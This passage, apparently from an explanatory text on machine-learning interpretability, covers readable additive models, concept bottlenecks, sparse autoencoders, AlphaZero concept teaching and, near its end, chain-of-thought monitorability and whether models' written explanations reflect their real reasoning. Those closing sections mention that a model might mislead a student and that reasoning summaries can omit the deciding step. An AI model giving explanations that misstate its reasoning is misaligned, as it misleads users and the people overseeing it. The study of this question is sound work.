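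Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on the records of pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. The model had 46 curves and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient's other terms are all zero, a baseline risk of 10% becomes about 8% below age 50 and about 14% at 86.

The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where most healthy people are, because the dataset contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared it had entered normal heart rates as zero, which a test score would not have revealed.

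### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues chose pneumonia because of a large project run twenty years earlier, in the mid-1990s. It tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each variable a single fixed weight. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

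The rule described the data correctly. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner, according to Caruana (2017).

Acting on the rule would have taken away the intensive care that kept asthmatics' death rate low. A model trained on the records could estimate P(death | asthma, usual care), and usual care for asthmatics meant intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs P(death | asthma, sent home), which is much higher, but few asthmatics in the data had been sent home. More data of the same kind would only have led the model to predict low risk for asthmatics with more confidence.

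The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided against using the networks because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

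The 2015 additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both patterns. An expert can set the curve for any of these conditions to zero or redraw it, but the records don't show how high the redrawn curve should go, so the repair is a medical judgement. The repair may also be incomplete, because wheezing is another of the 46 variables and its curve could reflect part of the same effect.

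Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the original version correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under existing care. The curve for asthma was useful because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. An oncologist who saw a falling curve for an unfamiliar gene would have no such knowledge to check it against.

### When there are thousands of curves

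Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a model with 3,956 variables and 4,456 terms. They showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk for each of three patients, rather than trying to examine every term.

One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The chart shows six terms for her, all of them drugs, mostly for cancer. Their values are exact, unlike those in a LIME chart, because they are parts of the model's own sum. But they add up to only 1.54 in log odds, which raises her risk from the average of 9% to about 31%. The other 4,450 terms, which the chart leaves out, account for more than two thirds of the distance to 93%.

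A relapse model with a curve for each of 20,000 genes would take more than eight working weeks to read at one minute per curve. Many of the curves would also change after retraining, because the model can use one correlated gene in place of another.

### Predicting through named concepts

Curves don't help with images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A concept-bottleneck model instead estimates properties that people can name, then predicts from those estimates alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions, ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ). For a slide of a breast tumour, x is the image, ĉ could hold estimates of how large the nuclei are, how many cells are dividing and how far the cells still form glands, and ŷ is the tumour's grade. A pathologist who disagrees with the estimate for dividing cells can correct it and run f again. To train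 the model, experts have to label every training image with its grade and every concept.

The main weakness is leakage, which means that a concept's estimate contains information unrelated to the concept. Probabilities have room for this extra information, since ten of them rounded to two decimals can form about 10²⁰ combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten yes-or-no answers. If g and f learn together, training favours any use of that room that improves the final prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped predict "male". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that an estimate of 0.83 for "young" then no longer means an 83% chance that the person is young. Correcting the concept can also have unexpected effects,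 because the correction deletes the extra information.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. Researchers measure it as how much more information about the answer the estimate of a concept carries than the concept's true value does. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), this excess was 0.05 for the standard design and about 0.10 for two designs that describe each concept more richly. It was only 0.002 for a fourth design, but that design's concepts don't explain its predictions, because it predicts the answer from the image without using them.

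Rounding every estimate to yes or no before passing it to f reduces leakage but does not always remove it, and it can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs therefore also give f other information from the image, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that removing that information can make predictions substantially worse. For the relapse score, nobody has a list of named concepts that covers what 20,000 genes reveal, so researchers would first have to find such concepts inside a trained network.

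### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype model compares a new case with a small set of stored examples, called prototypes. For an image, a network turns every patch into a list of numbers and finds the patch closest to each prototype. The score for an answer is Σₖ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the similarity between prototype k and its closest patch, and wₖ is the weight learned for that prototype during training. A pathologist could see that one corner of her slide resembled a stored patch from an earlier tumour, and how much that similarity added to the score. Because the comparison is part of the calculation, it describes the model faithfully, whereas a heat map drawn afterwards may not.

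The network measures similarity between its internal representations of image patches, so it may match two patches because of the colour of the stain, while the pathologist assumes they match because of the shape of the nuclei.

A hospital can also keep the black box unchanged and explain a prediction by looking up the past patients most similar to the new one. Distances calculated from thousands of raw gene measurements are nearly all alike, so programs often compare the model's internal activity instead, which gives more weight to whatever the model uses. This makes the neighbours more relevant to the prediction, but the model's mistakes also affect which neighbours are chosen. If the wolf classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, this method would probably retrieve photographs of real wolves in snow. Those photographs would all be correctly labelled, so a user could easily take them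 as confirmation of the wrong prediction.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would change the output, for example "your loan would have been approved if you had $1,000 less debt". To find one, a program takes the case x, the model f and a target t, and solves

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) ≤ t.

The explanation depends on how the user defines the distance d. A common choice is Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ, where sᵢ is the usual spread of variable i. In the small model f = 2a + 3bc, a patient with all three measurements at 1 has a score of 5. Suppose the target is 4 and every spread is 1. Lowering either b or c by a third is enough, so there are two equally good answers. If d adds up squared differences instead, the best solution lowers a by 0.11 and both b and c by 0.14.

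Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on x′, which avoids the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP. But x′ may not describe a possible patient. In the example with 1,000 weak signals, each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and a typical patient who relapses has a total 50 above the dividing line. The prediction flips if one variable falls by 50 standard deviations, which never happens. It also flips if all 1,000 fall by 0.05, a change too small for a laboratory to notice in any single gene. Both changes add up to a distance of 50, and the oncologist learns nothing about her patient from either.

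Developers can add a penalty for improbable patients, so that the program minimises d(x, x′) − γ ln p(x′), where p(x′) is the estimated probability density at x′ and γ weights the penalty. But 500 patients are far too few to estimate p for 20,000 correlated genes without strong assumptions. The program could instead choose x′ from among real patients, which ensures that x′ is possible, but with so many variables even the nearest one differs from the patient in thousands of ways.

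A counterfactual can describe a possible patient and still be a poor guide to action. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, since one applicant may find it easy to pay off $1,000 and another may not. For the pneumonia model, one accurate counterfactual would be that a patient's predicted risk would be lower if she had asthma.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, users can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10%. A readable model also helps people add facts from outside the data. COMPAS, for example, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is,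 and many judges may not know this, so they can't adjust for it properly.

Rudin's point about wrong explanations holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for every counterfactual, which makes a claim about only one altered case and can be exactly true. The stronger part of Rudin's argument is that readable models are often just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

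The usual reply is that this holds only for tables whose columns are already meaningful. In images, sequences and text, meaning depends on how the pixels, sequence elements or words combine. A model that gives each word a weight is easy to read, but it can't distinguish "problems" from "no more problems" unless someone adds the phrase as a variable. Rudin answers that image models can be readable in other ways, such as by comparing images with examples, without losing accuracy.

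The AUC figures below give an idea of the difference.

| Data | Readable model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia records, 46 variables | Curves and pairs: 0.858 | Boosting: 0.849 |
| Readmission records, 3,956 variables | Curves and pairs: 0.783 | Boosting: 0.784 |
| Retinal photographs, man or woman | Named measurements: 0.78 | Deep network: 0.97 |

The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues, some of whom had developed the additive method, and the black boxes were those available in 2015. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) reports a similar result on three further medical datasets, where boosting did no better than logistic models. The retinal figures come from different teams and different photographs, so the gap of 0.19 is only a rough indication. It is still large, and it exists because the network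 uses cues that nobody has named. For protein structures and open-ended text, no readable model comes close enough to the best black boxes to make such a comparison useful.

Readable models can also lose accuracy on tabular data if they are too simple. The gap of 0.09 in the 1990s pneumonia study was between neural networks and logistic regression, whose fixed weights can't fit a curved relationship. So the loss depends on whether people know which variables and combinations to include, and the type of data is only a rough guide to whether they do.

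Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems to suit the relapse score. The score's data form a table, but few people can interpret its thousands of columns, and nobody can say in advance how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

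### Simulators that AI helps to write

In science, a readable model is often a simulator, a program whose parts stand for things such as a hormone or a channel in a cell membrane. Building one takes expert work, and AI can now do some of it. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, describes a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting models. The three also worked on ModelSMC, a method for the building step. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a kidney and a neuron.

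ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate simulators and repeats three operations:

1. A language model rewrites some of the candidates' code, using earlier versions and comments on how they performed.
2. The method runs each new candidate m many times and estimates how probable the real data are under it, p(data | m) = ∫ p(data | m, θ) p(θ) dθ. Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, such as the strength of a channel. Averaging over them counts against a simulator that fits only when someone tunes it finely.
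3. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method discards weak ones and copies strong ones.

For the kidney, the team took a published simulator of potassium in the blood and replaced its mechanism for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC then had to infer the missing mechanism from 40 measurements taken on four diets. It consistently arrived at mechanisms close to the original. This shows the method can repair a simulator, but the original dates from 2022, so it may have been in the language model's training data.

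In the neuron test, ModelSMC went beyond restoring a deleted part and used ten real recordings to look for channels missing from a standard simulator of how neurons fire. In nine of ten runs, the top-ranked addition was a slow potassium current called the M-type current. Reporting only the best simulator would have hidden that several versions with a further channel fitted about equally well. The data therefore did not determine the full list of missing channels.

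The population didn't improve the fit, since a version that revised only one candidate at a time did slightly better on both the kidney and the neuron. Wahl and colleagues left out black-box predictors because they lack interpretable mechanisms, so the results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable simulator. *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, 2026) compared learned methods on 20 physical datasets. AutoSim, in which AI agents write and revise simulators, had the lowest error on nine.

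Some systems may not have parts that people can follow. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) that he could trace, from one cell type to the next, how a retina processes motion, but that this approach has not worked for the cortex.

Recognisable parts can also give false confidence. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, so recordings of walking flies could not have exposed the wrong wiring. A researcher can test the M-type current more directly, by blocking it in a living neuron with a drug and comparing the change in firing with the simulator's prediction.

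## Finding a model's concepts and teaching them to experts

A concept-bottleneck model needs a list of named concepts before training starts, and for many problems no such list exists. Researchers can instead train a black-box model, then search its internal activity for concepts. A concept here is a property, such as a tissue pattern or a chess plan, that the model represents and that a person may be able to learn. If a network that grades tumour slides has learned a tissue pattern that no pathologist has named, finding it would let doctors check whether it matters in patients and, if so, learn to recognise it.

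### Directions and probes

At each layer, a network represents a case as a list of numbers, one for each unit's activity. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that a case with more of the concept lies further along it. Suppose a layer has three units, with average activity (3, 1, 2) on slides with many dividing cells and (1, 1, 2) on slides with few. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, 0), a rough estimate of the direction for "many dividing cells".

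A probe is a small model that learns to read a concept from the activity. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activities, w a list of weights and b a constant. The term w·h multiplies each activity by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers fit w and b to labelled cases, and w then serves as the concept's direction. Because a probe needs labels, it can find only concepts that people already have.

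A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but the network may not use it. Suppose the three-unit network calculates the tumour's grade from the second unit alone. A probe could read the number of dividing cells from the first unit, even though changing that unit would never change the grade. To check whether the network uses a concept, researchers can remove the concept's direction from the activity, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

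### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that nobody has labelled. This is a second network that learns to split a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers turned to this method because single units often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores them in overlapping directions. In a layer with 1,000 units, two random directions are typically nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.03), so the layer has plenty of room for more concepts than units.

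The autoencoder takes the activity h and calculates

f = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c.

Here f lists the activities of the features, which usually far outnumber the units, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

averaged over many cases. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Designers keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise long directions with tiny activities would make the penalty meaningless.

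Suppose one unit responds to large nuclei and another to dividing cells, and a fast-growing tumour activates both with a value of 1. The table compares two ways to represent this tumour when λ is 0.1.

| Features used | Best activities | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Large nuclei" (1, 0) and "dividing cells" (0, 1) | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| One combined feature (0.71, 0.71) | 1.36 | 0.003 | 0.136 | 0.139 |

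If the two patterns usually occur together, training will tend to produce the combined feature because it has the lower loss. A pathologist might name it "fast-growing tumour". The same network might yield two separate features with other slides, another λ or a different number of features. The autoencoder's output is therefore one possible description of the network's activity, which depends partly on the designer's choices.

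The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly too small, which is one way autoencoders lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at a single layer of a language model with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A list of features could therefore look complete but omit much of what the model relied on.

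### Known and unknown biology

Protein and genome models are good subjects for this method because biologists have independently labelled many of the sequences the models learn from. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known properties, such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with at most 46 single neurons per layer. Other features followed consistent patterns that had no label, and some pointed to proteins whose database entries seemed to be missing a label.

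Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences alone. One of its autoencoder features was active on the remains of viruses in bacterial genomes. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of an immune defence, which suggests that the feature tracks viral origin and not just one type of location in the genome.

In 2024, Nhat Minh Le and colleagues reported that some features in a pathology model trained on tissue slides rose and fell with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell. They did not find such features in a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the features seem to come from training on tissue.

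The evidence in all three cases is mainly agreement with what biologists already knew. This is a sensible way to test the method, but it can't validate the features that match no label. Those would require an experiment, such as mutating the part of a protein where the feature is active and measuring what the protein can no longer do.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research into how AI models work internally has a similar problem and a deeper one. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for tracing a model's mechanisms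 have all produced plausible findings in networks with random weights, as some heat maps did.

The paper demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked in its activity for signs of whether each review was positive. Several components of the activity correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

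The correlations, like the salmon's apparent emotions, come from running many tests without correcting for their number. A researcher who tests 240 components at the 5% level should expect about 12 false alarms, and can avoid most of them by lowering the threshold to 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. Such a correction does not remove the probe's success, because even random weights turn different words into different numbers. "Wonderful" and "terrible" therefore produce distinguishable patterns of activity, and the probe learns from the labelled sentences which patterns go with which sentiment. The probe correctly shows that the information is present, but it would be a mistake to report that the network had learned the concept of sentiment.

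The same explanation may apply to Heap and colleagues' 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. The text itself has structure, and some of it survives random processing. The fact that a feature is easy to name is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it, although the finding does not make the features of trained models illusory.

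#### Comparing with randomised copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a probe reads a tissue pattern from a trained network with 81% accuracy, and that its accuracy on 20 randomised copies averages 72% and never exceeds 76%. The p-value is

(1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (number of copies + 1) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

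The finding passes the 5% threshold, but training accounts for only about 9 percentage points of the accuracy. A comparison with guessing would have suggested 31.

Researchers can answer other questions by shuffling the labels, randomising one block of layers or comparing with a partly trained version of the network. They can also rotate the activity at random, which mixes all the units together without losing information. A linear probe should do about as well after the rotation, but a claim that a particular neuron represents a concept should fail. Several of these checks take no more computation than a single run of the network, so a network's size doesn't justify leaving them out.

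#### When several explanations fit

Randomised copies cannot help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two components, u and v, is active, and both are active in this case. To test u, a researcher switches off everything else, sees that the output is still 1 and concludes that u is the mechanism. The same test on v would support v. The table compares three explanations with the network's behaviour.

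| Switched off | Network's output | "Only u matters" | "Only v matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper scores an explanation e by its average error over a set of questions,

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the set, D measures the error and E is the average. Over the four questions in the table, "only u matters" and "only v matters" are each wrong a quarter of the time, and "either is enough" is never wrong. Real networks do contain such backups, and researchers have found that when they switch off one component, others sometimes compensate.

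Researchers should therefore state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them. Following this advice completely is hard because a network with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs to switch off, and backups may involve more than two components.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. A biologist who will test a feature in the laboratory anyway can skip most of these checks, although a few randomised copies are far cheaper than a failed experiment. A hospital that cites a feature as a reason to trust a diagnosis needs them, because no later experiment will correct a mistake.

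### Are networks already readable?

Sparse autoencoders may also be solving a smaller problem than researchers thought. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most single neurons are readable and that the field misread the main evidence for superposition. He had helped to produce that evidence.

Earlier results suggested that few neurons could be interpreted. In 2023 an Anthropic team rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Late layers of InceptionV1, an early image network, also seemed to mix unrelated things.

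Cammarata now attributes much of this to weak tools and an old design. After some ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, which covers each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

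A neuron's training history often explains why it responds to what looks like a mixture of inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training continued, and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

The percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how much weak activity is included. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the numbers as a rough guide. A motivated reader can connect almost any two topics, so the estimates would be more convincing if the raters had also judged artificial mixtures of neurons without knowing which were mixtures.

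*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. During 2025, Nanda's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it could measure progress, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

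Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they seem to measure different things. A person may be able to name most of a model's neurons and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Similarly, in the sum of 1,000 weak signals, every variable was labelled, but no one could follow the result by looking at the variables one at a time.

Two studies in November 2026 supported parts of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons active and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains a pairing that would otherwise seem arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts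 at once about 1% of the time or less. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so being able to interpret individual neurons did not mean that each fact was stored in one place.

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that few neurons matter much for any one word. The team tested a model that sends each word through only some of its blocks. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

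inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has a readable job. It does suggest that a single output gets harder to follow as models grow, since a person would have to read many more neurons to account for it.

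These studies examined language and image models, so the question remains open for biology. If better tools made the neurons of protein models equally readable, Simon and Zou's count of 46 matched neurons would be far too low, and biologists could study such models without an autoencoder, which loses information.

### An orbit model without a law of gravity

No extraction method can find a principle the model never learned. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the sequences of positions, and it learned to predict future positions very accurately.

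The team then trained the network a little further to output the force of gravity on the planets. In Newton's law that force is

F = GMm/r²,

where M and m are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is the same constant everywhere. The network's forces did not fit this law. They implied a different law for each subset of the data that the team examined.

A network can predict a planet's orbit accurately without learning the law of gravity, because a planet that circles one star keeps repeating the same ellipse. The network could work out the ellipse from the first few positions and continue it. It could also use one rule for heavy stars and another for light ones, without representing how force depends on mass. The Transmitter calls the result a patchwork of heuristics and compares it to Ptolemy's circles.

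The experiment is limited evidence about AI models in general. It tested what the network could easily learn to output, and the network might contain a law in a form that this test missed. The network was also trained only on orbits. Ellipses would be less useful to a network that also had to predict the motion of falling stones and spacecraft with engines, and such a network might learn something closer to Newton's law.

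Researchers who extract a concept should check that the same direction or feature represents it throughout the data. A researcher might have found a convincing direction for "force" in one group of solar systems and a different one in the next. Likewise, a feature of the relapse model that seems to represent immune response should do so in patients from different hospitals and with different types of tumour.

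### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a better chance of finding knowledge that people lack, because programs have long played better than any human. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a search through possible continuations with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

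They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps someone solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They were mainly interested in concepts that motivate a plan several moves long, which a method that examines one position at a time would miss. The procedure had four steps:

1. Take a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and a worse line that it rejects. Find a direction v that gives higher values to the network's activity along the preferred line, while keeping Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible.
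2. Keep the concept only if it contains information that is present in the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games but missing from its activity on human games.
3. Keep it only if a second network that doesn't yet know the concept can learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.
4. Find positions that express the concept strongly, and turn them into puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

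An invented example shows why the first step keeps the sum of absolute values small. Suppose the activity of three units differs between the two lines by (0.5, 0, −0.1) on average, and v must separate the lines by at least 1. The vector (2, 0, 0) does this with a sum of 2, while using only the third unit would require (0, 0, −10), with a sum of 10. The method therefore picks out the few units that best distinguish the lines. It assumes that concepts are directions, so it can miss any that the network represents in a more complicated way.

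The novelty filter would pass a concept direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) if human games varied mainly along the network's first and second units and AlphaZero's games varied mainly along the first and third. Activity from the human games could then account for the 0.6 but not the 0.8, while activity from AlphaZero's games could account for both. Even so, a particular grandmaster may already know a concept that passes the filter. Schut and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's games spread over more dimensions of the network's activity than human games, although the board positions in human games were more varied. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. It could also be because the network learned only from AlphaZero's games and so represents them in finer detail.

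In one puzzle produced by the procedure, most players would capture a piece with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps the advantage. The ideas are familiar, but they go against what players usually learn to do in such a position. Schut and colleagues report that this combination was typical of the concepts they found. They suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, whereas AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

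The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from a black-box model, but the study had only four players. It compared them with their own earlier results, not with grandmasters who had practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round. The players may also have worked out that the solution was usually a quiet, surprising move, which would help them in the test without teaching them any particular concept. A second group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves based on other concepts would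 help separate these explanations.

The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays so well. An oncologist who learned to agree with the relapse model could not be as sure that it was right, and might be learning its mistakes. A similar study in medicine would therefore have to score doctors against patient outcomes.

### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a stricter test in 1988. His weak criterion for machine learning requires only that a program predict better as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in a form people can read. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach this to people, who must then perform better than people who studied the same data alone.

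Some early programs produced readable knowledge from the start. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules for interpreting the output of mass spectrometers, instruments that help chemists identify molecules. Later programs learned comprehensible rules for predicting the local shape of proteins. A chemist could read and apply such a rule without first having to extract it from the program. According to King, we still don't know how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. AlphaZero seems to have invented some such concepts, but they come without descriptions in words, and finding them takes a separate method.

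The AlphaZero study can't show whether its teaching met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, because it had no self-taught group.

In 2021 Lun Ai, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues used simple two-player games to compare people who received rules learned by a program with people who taught themselves. The people given rules did better than the self-taught group if the rules were simple enough to use, but worse if the rules were too complex, even though the rules were correct. A faithful explanation can therefore harm an expert's performance, which is a reason to test explanations on people before using them in a clinic.

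### Teaching through conversation

A fixed set of puzzles cannot adapt to what a particular student finds confusing. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models teach what they know through conversation. Over many turns, the model would keep track of what the user already understands and offer help without waiting for the right question. The user would also come to understand better how the model works.

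In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could converse might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then introduce a new concept, labelled "super_chess_37", through puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. A related technique adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that no existing word fits, so that both the user and the model can refer to it.

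Such teaching would be hard to evaluate because the explanation changes with each student's answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for students in some tests, but that it is still essential to measure practical results, such as whether people find errors faster. Michie's comparison would suit the chess tutor. One group of players could learn through conversation while another studied the same positions and solutions alone, and both could then try new puzzles.

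A conversation can also leave out important parts of what a model does, and a model might mislead its student. Kim and colleagues therefore think methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's internal activity while asking it to explain what has changed. Because the researchers would know what they had altered, they could catch some explanations that sounded plausible but were false.

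## Explanations that language models write for their own answers

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model replies in ordinary sentences. If the oncologist gives a model her patient's records and asks whether to recommend chemotherapy, she may get a page of clear argument in the vocabulary of her own field, which is far easier to read than a chart of gene attributions. But the page may not describe how the model reached its recommendation, and whether it does depends partly on when the model wrote it.

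### Before the answer, after it, or about another model

Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer. They produce text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares this text to working memory. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before it produces the next piece of text, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written reasoning. On an easy question, the model may not need the written reasoning, and then the answer may not depend on it.

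A justification comes after the answer, for instance when the oncologist asks "Why?", so it can't have caused the answer. It may still describe the cause correctly, but the model could probably have written an equally fluent justification for a different answer.

A language model can also explain another model's output. A hospital might give a language model the relapse score and a SHAP chart and ask for a paragraph in plain English. The language model has only the score and the chart, so any fault in the chart carries over into the paragraph. The hospital can check the paragraph as it checks the chart, by changing a gene's activity in the input and running the relapse model again.

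Users can read this kind of explanation without realising it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries of their reasoning, not the reasoning itself, and that one of Anthropic's display settings showed a summary written by a model. A summary can leave out the step that decided the answer.

### Planting a hint

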